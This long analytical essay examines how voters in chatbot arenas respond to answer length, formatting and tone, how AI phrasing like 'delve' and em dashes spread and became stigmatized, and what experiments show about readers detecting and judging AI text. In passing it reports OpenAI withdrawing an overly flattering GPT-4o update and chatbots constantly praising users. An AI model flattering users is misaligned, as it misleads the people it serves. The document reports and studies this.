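*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) suggests how the growing length of answers could affect the coefficients. The study uses 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The researchers reconstructed the text each person could see when voting, then estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together, with a separate score for each model.

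Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. An advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning for bold text, 16.8% for varied vocabulary and 8.3% for length. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, because long answers repeat common words and would score lower if measured as a whole. These percentages aren't directly comparable with LMArena's figures, because they used plain differences between answers instead of proportional ones.

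Length was more strongly associated with winning among shorter answers. For these, a length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers.

Saturation would produce this pattern, which can look like a change of taste. The two percentages correspond to coefficients of about 0.37 and 0.06. Suppose that three-quarters of an arena's comparisons are between short answers and one-quarter between long ones. The average coefficient is then about 0.29, so extra length raises the odds by 34%. If the proportions reverse as models write more, the average drops to about 0.14, and extra length raises the odds by 15%. An analyst who saw only the averages could conclude that people had come to like length much less, although every voter would still judge the original answers the same way.

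LMArena measures length differences proportionally, so 200 extra tokens count for less when added to 1,000 than when added to 200. This allows for some saturation, but the French results suggest that it may not allow for enough. The middle half of Compar:IA's answers run from 380 to 1,138 tokens, so a typical long answer is about three times as long as a typical short one. If only proportions mattered, an extra token would count about a third as much in a long answer as in a short one, but the estimated coefficient among long answers is about a sixth of the one among short answers.

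On this reasoning, LMArena's length coefficient should have fallen by more than 4% between 2024 and 2025, because answers grew longer. Voters' taste for length may have grown stronger and offset the saturation. Or overlapping votes may have concealed a larger fall, or voters on the two sites may respond to length differently. A stable coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of stable taste than it first appears.

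In the French comparison, Zilinskas and colleagues did not change the length of otherwise identical answers, so the short and long comparisons may differ in other ways. For example, a very short answer may be a refusal or leave out half of what the person asked for. Voters would then reject it for what is missing, whatever their taste for length.

Voters could also seem to lose their taste for lists when better models replace weak ones in an arena, even if their tastes stay the same. For pairs of models in the lowest third of Compar:IA's ratings, an advantage of one standard deviation in lists was associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning, while for pairs in the highest third it was associated with 5.4% lower odds. But the ratings come from the same votes, so this comparison can't show that voters judge strong models differently.

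Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, which moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. They found no evidence that the adjusted ranking agreed better with independent tests of ability. Long or well-organized answers may win because they are more useful, in which case the adjustment would remove some credit for real quality along with any bias.

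### Tone and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

None of these counts measures the recognizable AI phrasing that many people complain about. But in the April 2025 analysis, Chen, Chiang and colleagues did measure tone roughly, by having an AI model from Google label each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They added these labels and the number of emoji to the style-control formula.

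Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The effects were much smaller after accounting for which models wrote the answers, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive and -0.026 for neutral. Much of the success of cheerful answers may therefore come from the models that write them. The number of emoji made almost no difference. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to people who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These figures come from a single analysis, so they cannot show whether the taste for cheerfulness was growing or fading.

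A dispute in April 2025 showed how a developer could benefit from voters' preferences. Meta had entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the arena. After users raised questions, LMArena said that this version was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on 8 April. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers, and added the version of the model that Meta had made available for download to the arena.

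Caoui estimates that the customized version wrote the longest answers, used the most bold text and had the most positive tone of the Meta models in his data. Its rank fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone. This fits the view that quick votes reward long, emphatic and enthusiastic answers, but it is a single case, and some of the length may have been useful.

People also typically vote after short conversations, which average 1.3 turns in Caoui's data (a turn is one prompt and its reply). A person who enjoys an enthusiastic answer to one question may tire of that style after weeks of use, and an arena vote would not record that change.

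Companies can also select for such answers without training a model on votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues criticize LMArena for letting some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Some of the advantage this gives them is luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. If the versions differ mainly in style, the winner will also tend to be the one whose style voters like best. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to keep all tested versions visible and limit how many a company could submit at once.

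This kind of selection complicates any comparison over time. If voters reward bold text, companies will choose to release versions that use more of it. Once answers have more bold text, adding still more may bring little benefit. Analysts could then see the coefficient for bold text fall even though voters still like it.

### Differences between voters, prompts and voting pages

Voters' tastes differ so much that a change in who votes could easily move the averages. In Caoui's main estimates, the weight voters give to length averages 0.69, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between voters. If the weights follow a bell curve, as his model assumes, about a quarter of voters prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, and 44% prefer the one with less bold text. Caoui finds that people largely agree about the value of a capable model and differ more over formatting and tone.

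Researchers who ranked the models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users also found that the rankings differed widely. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with running scores. The large gap between the methods suggests that much of the disagreement is noise, since each person's votes cover only a small part of the possible pairs. But even a correlation of 0.43 leaves room for considerable differences between people.

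*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova and colleagues, 2026) found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement and that a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. The fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 dataset do not include voters' ages, so an analyst could not adjust for the site's audience becoming younger or older.

The mix of prompts can also have a large effect. In Caoui's estimates, a table adds most to an answer's value when people want facts or practical advice, and slightly reduces it in writing tasks. Between his two periods, practical advice grew as a share of prompts, requests for facts rose from 33% to 41%, and writing tasks fell from 23% to 14%. Combining his average weight for each topic with these shares gives tables an overall weight of 0.17 in 2024 and 0.24 in 2025, so the change in topics alone would make tables look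 about 40% more valuable.

Adjusting for topic requires labeling prompts the same way over the whole period. The share of prompts that LMArena classed as tests of instruction following fell sharply in 2025, mostly because LMArena had switched to a different AI model to label them. In a trial on a small set of prompts, 57% of those the old model put in this category belonged there, compared with 89% for the new model. An analyst who used the published labels could mistake this correction for a change in what people asked.

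Bold text appears to count for less in longer conversations. On Compar:IA, an advantage of one standard deviation in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. Those figures adjust only for the models and other formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well lowers them to 15.8% and 3.1%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text may help people find the main points when they have little else to judge by. They also note that people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may come from the kind of task or the quality of the first answers.

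Under the May 2025 interface, models that entered later in a session had to continue from other models' answers. Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote of a session, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The Gemini models did better when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Since a model's results can depend on when in a session the vote is cast, how much length or formatting counts may depend on it too.

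Waiting time may also influence votes. In Scale AI's data, voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought. Caoui suggests the opposite for arena voters, who like reasoning models less than the models' test scores would predict, perhaps because these models work through a problem before they answer and so are slow. The arena data don't include how long each answer took to appear. If long answers also take longer to appear, some of the effect analysts attribute to length may come from the wait.

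### A test with the 2024 and 2025 votes

The estimates from Caoui and from Zilinskas and colleagues combine votes from different dates, so they do not show a month-by-month trend. ascl1u, an independent analyst, used regression to look for text features that win votes in LMArena's 2025 dataset, but that dataset covers only a few months and has the same limitation. The two public datasets that Caoui used would allow a more direct test of whether tastes changed. They contain 106,134 votes from 2024 and 135,634 from 2025, with the full conversations.

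An analyst could fit both years at once and let the weight of length differ between them:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A - s_B + (g + d·t)·z

Here z is the proportional difference in length, and t is 0 for votes from 2024 and 1 for votes from 2025. The weight of length in 2024 is g, and d is the change in that weight by 2025. The formula can include similar terms for headers, lists and bold text. If z were rescaled by the same number in both years, a change in the spread of lengths would not look like a change in taste. Arena-Rank, the ranking software Arena released in February 2026, makes it easier to treat both years in the same way.

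To separate saturation from a change in taste, the analyst would compare answers of similar length across the two years. One calculation could use only pairs where both answers have 300 to 600 tokens, and another only pairs where both have 800 to 1,200. If the weight of length fell in both ranges, saturation would be an unlikely explanation. If it fell only in the overall average and stayed the same within each range, longer answers would probably explain the fall.

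Votes from 17 April to 26 May 2025 came mostly from the old interface, as did all the votes from 2024, so comparing these two groups would largely avoid the effect of the redesign. For the later months, the analyst could keep only the first vote in each session, which would retain about 70% of the votes. The analyst would also need to relabel all the prompts with a single classifier to give each topic the same weight in both years.

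The datasets are large enough for the basic test. After removing ties, "both are bad" votes and repeated votes within a session, each year would have somewhat more than 60,000 votes. That would be enough to detect a change of roughly 0.03 in a length coefficient of 0.25, or about an eighth. If the votes were split by length, topic and interface, only larger changes would be detectable. The smaller share of "both are bad" votes in 2025 could also affect the result, because it changes which comparisons produce a winner.

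This test would measure a change in the average voter, since the 2025 dataset identifies people only within a session. It would also compare different answers, mostly from different models. For a stricter test, researchers could show new voters saved pairs from 2024, without the models' names, and count how often they choose the longer answer. With 10,000 pairs and one new vote on each, they could detect a change of about 2 percentage points from the original votes. They could also shorten some of the answers without removing any information, to measure how much of the preference is for length itself.

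## Recognizable AI phrasing: word counts, complaints and corrections

The arena analyses count tokens, headers and bold passages, but many complaints about chatbots concern particular wording, such as the verb "delve" or a compliment at the start of an answer. Researchers have counted such phrases in millions of scientific papers and web pages, and journalists and editors have publicly complained about them since 2024.

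This evidence concerns writers, critics and ordinary users, who can behave differently. A writer may delete "delve" so that colleagues won't suspect a chatbot wrote the text, even if the writer has nothing against the word. A critic may mock the word in a newspaper column but be one of the few people who notice it. An ordinary user may like an answer less because the word is in it, and only this reaction is a taste in chatbot answers. The word counts are fairly good evidence that some writers dropped a few notorious words in 2024, but almost no evidence of what ordinary readers like.

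### When each habit became notorious

"Delve" was the first word to be recognized as AI phrasing, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites public posts about it from 30 March to 1 April 2024. Researchers were publishing lists of other suspicious words in the same weeks. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, found that between 2022 and 2023 the use of "intricate" in scholarly papers rose by 117%, "commendable" by 83% and "meticulous" by 59%.

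Complaints about the em dash followed about a year later. On 15 May 2025 the British magazine Prospect (2025) called it a byword for the blandest AI-generated text. Later that month, Every's *What the Em Dash Says About AI-assisted Writing—And Us* (2025) described an editorial meeting where the staff wondered whether to stop using it. Lee's Bloomberg column *Is This a ChatGPT Hyphen — or Just Good Writing?* (2025) discussed the stigma the mark had acquired. By July, *The Stylistics of ChatGPT* (2025), on the linguistics blog Ace Linguist, had also listed emoji before headings and constant praise of the user among ChatGPT's habits. Praise was already a public issue because OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April.

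The most detailed catalogue is *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers. The group has tracked AI text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The guide covers "not X but Y" and similar constructions, with examples dating back to August 2024. It also lists groups of three as a sign, according to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries*. The guide was well known outside Wikipedia by October 2025, when FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* quoted its line "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

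The volunteers also sort the typical words by period, with a warning that the boundaries are rough. These are some of their examples.

| Period | Words typical of AI text |
|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | delve, intricate, tapestry, pivotal, underscore |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | align with, fostering, showcasing, pivotal, underscore |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |
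| From mid-2026 | clearer, dependable, practical, quietly, steady |

Someone who complained about "delve" in 2024 and complains about "quietly" in 2026 may have the same taste as before, because they may dislike whatever phrase currently marks a text as machine-made. A developer who trained a chatbot to avoid "delve" would satisfy this person only until they came to recognize another phrase as a sign of AI writing.

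The volunteers compiled their list to find undisclosed AI text, so it is poor evidence of what readers enjoy. They worry mainly about the less visible faults that such phrasing can point to. They ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem, since removing them could just make AI text harder to detect.

### Who complains

The people who complain in print are mostly journalists, editors, academics and Wikipedia volunteers. They read and write far more than most people, and some have professional reasons to resent machine-written text. Prospect put ChatGPT's users at 800 million in May 2025. If a million of them had complained about em dashes, we would still have known the views of only one user in 800.

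A growing number of complaints is also weak evidence of growing dislike. Suppose 1% of users have always found opening praise irritating, and one in a hundred of those says so online. With 100 million users there would be 10,000 complaints, and with 800 million there would be 80,000, even though the share of irritated users hadn't changed. News coverage also adds to the complaints, because people who hear that the em dash is a sign of AI start to notice it.

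Complaints about AI phrasing in essays, emails and encyclopedia articles may not apply to chatbot answers. An em dash in an email can make the reader suspect that the sender let a machine write it, but people using a chatbot already know that a machine wrote the answer. Someone who resents AI phrasing from a colleague might therefore not mind it from ChatGPT.

### Measuring a word against its past

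Researchers measure how chatbots have affected writing by comparing how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) used this method to estimate that at least 10% of 2024 abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, were written with help from a chatbot. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied a refined version of the method to the full text of about 1.2 million papers published from 2017 to 2025.

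For each word, Holzwarth and colleagues calculate the monthly share of papers that contain it from 2018 to 2022, fit a straight line through those shares, and extend it to 2025. On this basis, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%, an excess of 17 percentage points.

They then convert the excess into a minimum share of papers written with a chatbot's help:

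q = (1 - b) × p_human + b × p_AI

Here q is the share of papers that contain the word, and b is the share written with a chatbot's help. The terms p_human and p_AI are the chances that the word appears in a paper written without a chatbot and in one written with it. Nobody knows p_AI, but it can't exceed 1, so b must be at least (q - p_human)/(1 - p_human). For "these" the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25% of abstracts.

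Counting a single word gives a low minimum for AI use because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers with at least one word from a larger set, chosen from 379 words that became unusually common in 2024. With this method, the estimate for December 2025 rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have stayed on its earlier course. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may instead pick up chatbot words or avoid them, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) offers some evidence of imitation, reporting that "delve" and "meticulous" are turning up more in everyday conversation.

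Changes in topic also affect word counts. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of some 72,000 words changed significantly in frequency, and 45% of those became less common. To find out which changes came from chatbots, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the older texts and checked which words it added or removed. They traced some of the changes to chatbots and others to new research topics.

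Popular ideas about AI vocabulary are also sometimes wrong. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 supposed chatbot words in articles from the publisher MDPI. ChatGPT had suggested some of them, including "moreover" and "furthermore", but those two became less common between 2021 and 2025. The share of articles containing "underscores", however, rose from 0.8% to 22.8%.

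Authors who use chatbots evidently tolerate much of this vocabulary, because they publish it under their own names, but they may not like it. In 2025 Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that authors used chatbots on 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and on 37% of papers from countries where most people are. An author writing in a second language may accept a stock phrase in order to get correct English.

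### The fall of "delve"

If people react against AI phrasing, they should use a word less once it becomes notorious as a sign of AI writing. Geng and Trotta (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025) looked for this decline in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on arXiv, a site for research papers, between January 2018 and December 2024. They compared words that well-known papers had singled out in March and April 2024 with words that had attracted less attention.

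The publicized words, which included "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing", began to fall in April 2024, and so did "delve". "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had linked them to ChatGPT that same month. Their paper had only 11 citations when they made the comparison, while the two papers behind the publicized words had 58 and 87. "Significant" is also so common that few readers would suspect a chatbot from seeing it.

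Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that might give them away. Other researchers had suggested that the fall in those words' use came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for that. Their objection counts against GPT-4o, but other model changes could still have contributed, because authors also use other chatbots and companies change their models between major releases.

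The formula for q shows why word counts alone can't settle this. Suppose that "delve" appears in 0.1% of abstracts written without a chatbot and in 4% of those written with one, and that authors use a chatbot for 20% of abstracts. The word then appears in 0.88% of all abstracts. That figure drops to 0.48% if a new model uses the word half as often, or if the model stays the same but authors delete the word from half of the AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. If everyone who writes without a chatbot gives up the word, the figure drops only to 0.80%. A large fall must therefore come mainly from AI-assisted text, but either the model or its users could have caused it.

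Two further pieces of evidence suggest that users, rather than changes in the models, caused at least the start of the fall. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini, which was released after the fall began, to revise real abstracts, and it still added words typical of AI text. When they told it not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used them less often but did not drop them completely. An author could therefore have kept using a chatbot and suppressed most of the telltale words with one sentence of instructions. The Wikipedia volunteers also consider "showcasing" typical of AI text until mid-2026, yet its use in arXiv abstracts peaked in early 2024, so authors had apparently begun to remove a word that the models were still producing.

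Changes in the models probably contributed more later. The volunteers report that "delve" became less frequent in late 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025. By then they no longer considered it typical of current AI text.

A direct test would be to ask successive dated versions of the popular models to revise the same set of old abstracts. If each new version used "delve" as often as the last while published abstracts used it less, authors must have been deleting it. If the word became less common in both the revised and the published abstracts, the models would be the more likely cause of the decline.

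Some authors explain why they avoid such phrasing. A researcher named Ward told the Star Tribune that she changes "delve" when she writes it because "It has this stigma now." A writer for McGill University gave up dash-filled sentences, semicolons and groups of three so that AI detectors used by teachers and reviewers would not flag the text. Both were protecting their reputations, and neither said that readers liked the old style less than before.

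Writers also seem to have avoided only a few words. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of their 379 words were more common in 2025 abstracts than in those from 2022. The words could still have declined after April 2024, since a word can drop from its peak and remain more common than before ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that "pivotal", one of the publicized words, still appeared in 15% of full biomedical papers in 2024. Many of those papers went through months of review, so their authors may have written them before the publicity.

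### A reversal in "Writing in Symbiosis"

Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, looked at style as a whole in computer science papers from arXiv and public messages from the chat platform Discord, covering January 2021 to December 2024. They measured how much the writing resembled that of the chatbot era and found that it moved toward this style, then back.

Their measure compares how well two language models predict a text. The first is a version of GPT-2 that they trained only on text from before 2022. The second is Llama 3 8B, a much newer model from Meta. A text gets a high score for "AI-likeness" if the newer model predicts it much better than the older one does.

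By mid-2023 the average gap between the two models had risen by 23% on Discord and by 15% in the papers. From late 2023 into 2024 it fell again, ending 18% below its peak on Discord and 12% below in the papers. This left both averages about 1% above where they started (1.23 × 0.82 and 1.15 × 0.88 are both about 1.01).

Doshi and Li think the reversal happened because AI-like writing became stigmatized and writers avoided it, especially in formal settings where they worried about editors and detectors. They call the study observational, and they did not ask any writers about their reasons.

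The details only partly fit this explanation. The fall began in late 2023, several months before "delve" became notorious and while the words Geng and Trotta studied were still becoming more common. It was also larger on Discord than in the papers, although people chatting about games have less reason to worry about an editor's objections. Some people were already suspicious of AI text in 2023, so avoidance could have begun early, but the publicity in spring 2024 can't have started the fall.

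Newer chatbots could have produced the same reversal by writing in a less uniform style. So could people who edited AI drafts to get past a detector without caring how the text read. The measure itself might also be responsible. Both language models were trained on text that ends at a fixed date. As people began to write about newer things, Llama 3's advantage over the older model would have shrunk even if nobody's style had changed. Doshi and Li adjusted for 100 broad topics, but this can miss new names and events within a topic.

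Geng and Trotta ran a detector called Binoculars on the first 1,000 arXiv papers of each year from 2018 to 2025. The average score hardly changed, so they saw no similar reversal. This is only weak evidence against Doshi and Li, because the detector gave similar scores to original abstracts and to versions that a chatbot had fully revised.

People differed in ways the averages don't show. Among 2,100 Discord users with enough messages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 18% moved toward AI-like style and 21% kept their older style or moved away from AI. Another 41% changed moderately while writing more about AI, and the rest fit none of these groups. Doshi and Li call the first two groups "Adopters" and "Resistors", which suggests deliberate choices. But people's writing also varies for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing each person's messages from 2021 with those from 2022 would show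 how many people would be classed as "Resistors" even without ChatGPT.

Even if people do avoid chatbot phrases, this is a change in how they write and may not be a change in which answers they prefer. A Discord user who stops using a phrase in their own messages may still pick the answer that contains it when comparing two chatbots.

### The em dash on the open web

On the wider web, by contrast, the em dash became more common after people learned to associate it with AI. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* gives half-yearly averages from 490,000 English-language pages. "AI vocabulary" covers 27 words and phrases such as "delve" and "pivotal", and "negative parallelism" means constructions like "not X but Y".

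| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The em dash was hardly more common in early 2025 than two years before. Its use then rose 78% within a year, the same year journalists made it famous as a sign of AI. AI vocabulary fell by 8% and negative parallelism by 13% in the last half-year, but a single dip could be due to chance or newer models.

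The average number of em dashes can rise even if some writers are avoiding them, because the amount of AI text has grown too. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages in a July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release, though it cautions that pages with a detectable date are not a random sample of the web. As a rough illustration, suppose AI-assisted pages make up 35% of the text and people writing without AI use 5 em dashes per 10,000 words. The AI-assisted pages would then need about 23 to produce the average of 11.2. If the other writers had halved their use to 2.5, the AI-assisted pages would need about 27 to produce the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether those writers cut back.

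The pattern was similar among newsletter writers, who might be expected to care about style. The Medium is the Message (2026), a personal blog, analyzed 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter site Substack and found a 5.7-fold rise in em dashes between 2021 and early 2026. This is a single count, and it doesn't separate authors who use chatbots from authors who like dashes. Still, such a rise would be surprising if most newsletter writers had reacted to the stigma as the McGill writer did.

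### What developers changed

Developers have acted on some of these complaints. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.1 would leave out em dashes if a user asked it to, which he called a "small-but-happy win". According to The Medium is the Message, OpenAI also published a post in which ChatGPT apologized for ruining the em dash.

This is evidence that some users wanted fewer em dashes, but it doesn't show how many. An option changes answers only for the people who ask for it. If OpenAI had thought that most users disliked em dashes, changing the default would have been the more obvious response. A company may also act because a joke at its expense has spread, or because ignoring any plain instruction looks like a fault.

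The Wikipedia volunteers describe a broader change in text from OpenAI's newest models since mid-2026, toward shorter sentences and more periods and commas. This could be a response to complaints about the em dash or a side effect of other changes in training. In October 2026 the volunteers still listed Markdown, the symbols chatbots use to produce bold text and headings, among the most common signs of new AI text on Wikipedia.

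Users seemed to want different things from OpenAI on flattery and warmth. The company withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but in August it restored GPT-4o after users objected to losing the model. It also gave GPT-5.1 a warmer default tone. The critics of flattery and the people who missed GPT-4o may have been different users, or many people may like a friendly tone and dislike only the compliments that come with it. Arena voters still tended to pick very positive answers over neutral ones in April 2025, the same month that complaints about flattery led to the withdrawal.

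Some of the demand for less recognizable phrasing probably comes from people who use chatbots to write text that other people will read. If employers treat em dashes as a sign of AI, someone has good reason to want none in a cover letter, but the same person may not mind them in an explanation of how mortgages work. A reward model trained on both kinds of request would learn a mild penalty for em dashes, which is unnecessary for the explanation and too weak for the letter. Developers could check for this difference by comparing how often users ask to remove em dashes from text they plan to send and from answers they only plan to read.

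## Experiments on recognizing and judging AI text

Writers who delete "delve" may be protecting their reputations, so their behavior doesn't show whether readers have come to like chatbot answers less. For a backlash against AI phrasing to change preference data, people would have to learn to recognize AI text through exposure, think less of it as a result, and act on that opinion when choosing between texts without knowing who wrote them.

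The share of readers affected could shrink a lot at each step between recognizing AI phrasing and choosing differently. Suppose 40% of readers learn to recognize the phrasing, a quarter of those think less of a text because of it, and half of that quarter choose differently as a result. Only 5% of all readers would then change their choices.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. People can learn to recognize AI text with the right kind of practice, and many think less of a text or its author once they believe AI was involved. But when general readers don't know who or what wrote a text, they tend to like AI prose slightly better than human prose. People with literary training reject AI prose most clearly.

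### Learning to recognize AI text

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice helps people recognize AI text. They had GPT-4o continue 672 Czech texts from many genres, then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words of the real one. Each of 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs. For each pair, they chose the text that was easier to read, guessed which one a person had written, and rated their confidence. One randomly chosen group found out after every pair whether they had guessed right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

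People with feedback guessed correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% without it. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct guess rose by about 5% with each pair, which would take someone from 55% to roughly 73% over fifteen pairs. The group without feedback did not improve, and its members made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

To improve, at least over one session, participants therefore had to find out which text came from the machine as well as read it. Chatbot users know that a machine wrote the answers they read, but they seldom see what a person would have written instead. This may be why participants who often used AI did no better than the rest.

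Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who often used chatbots for writing recognized AI text much better than others did, though the study began with only nine readers. They hired freelancers to judge English articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as National Geographic, and GPT-4o wrote the other half under the same titles. Four of the readers either did not use chatbots or did not use them for writing. They recognized 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, so they were close to guessing. The other five often used chatbots for writing, and they recognized 93% of the AI articles and mistook only 3% of the human ones for AI. These five judged 300 articles in all, including some by other models, and their majority vote was wrong once.

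The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

However, the comparison doesn't show that using chatbots taught them this. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who edit text or write advertising copy may pay more attention to wording than others and might have been good at the task after seeing only a few examples.

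Differences in what people used AI for may also explain why the two studies disagree. Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used AI, and someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without noticing its prose. The readers in the American study also read much longer texts and had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict.

Learning to recognize one model's writing may not help people recognize the next model's. One of the five experienced readers recognized at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers prompted o1-pro to disguise its style, this reader recognized none of its articles. Another reader, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, missed 20% of the AI texts in the batch with Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI.

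### The label and the prose

Someone who recognizes AI text may object to how it was made or dislike how it reads. Researchers can isolate the objection by showing people the same text and changing only who they believe wrote it. They can isolate the dislike of the writing by having people compare different texts without telling them who wrote each one.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) changed only what they told readers about the author. They gave 261 people in Japan texts such as a gratitude letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, all written by GPT-4o with minor human corrections. Participants rated the supposed author, then read that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of the text, and rated the author again.

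Across 990 evaluations, a higher percentage led to lower ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability. On a seven-point scale, likability ratings fell about half a point more for personal letters and emails than for factual descriptions.

Although the prose hadn't changed, some participants blamed it, complaining in 132 of 929 comments of a mechanical, cold or unnatural style. Learning that AI wrote a text may therefore make readers notice or imagine faults in sentences they accepted a few minutes earlier. Participants also answered the same questions twice in a row, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

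People who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI were more tolerant of its use. If people gain this knowledge by using chatbots, experience might weaken their objection to AI authorship rather than cause a backlash. But the more knowledgeable participants may have liked AI from the start.

Other experiments tested whether people rate a text differently when they believe AI wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that this belief had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported a consistent penalty for creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Telling participants about AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's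 Ross School of Business. The difference between the two papers is not good evidence that the penalty grew after 2023, because a larger set of experiments can detect a small effect that a smaller set misses.

Raj pointed out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments don't measure the quality of AI writing, because participants read the same text whether they believed a person or an AI wrote it. It is not yet known whether people will still rate text lower when they believe it is AI-written as such text becomes more common, according to Michigan Ross.

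Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They showed 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude, and named either a human author, Claude or nobody. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. This result is compatible with the 6.2% gap in the larger set of experiments, because the gap between the human and AI labels here was about 4%, and a study with only about 80 people per label could easily have missed an effect of that size.

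Participants typically guessed that the story had taken about two and a half hours to write when it was labeled as human-written, and six minutes when it was labeled as Claude's. Those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. Someone who marks down a text because it seems to have taken no effort may not object to its phrasing.

Marking text down because AI wrote it should have little effect on choices between two chatbot answers, since people know AI wrote both and would mark both down equally. Dislike of AI phrasing could affect their choices, but only if one answer contains more of it than the other.

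### Blind choices by trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI prose with the work of trained writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American master's programs in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages for each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works.

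The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the original author's style. The trained writers never judged their own work.

| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
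| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
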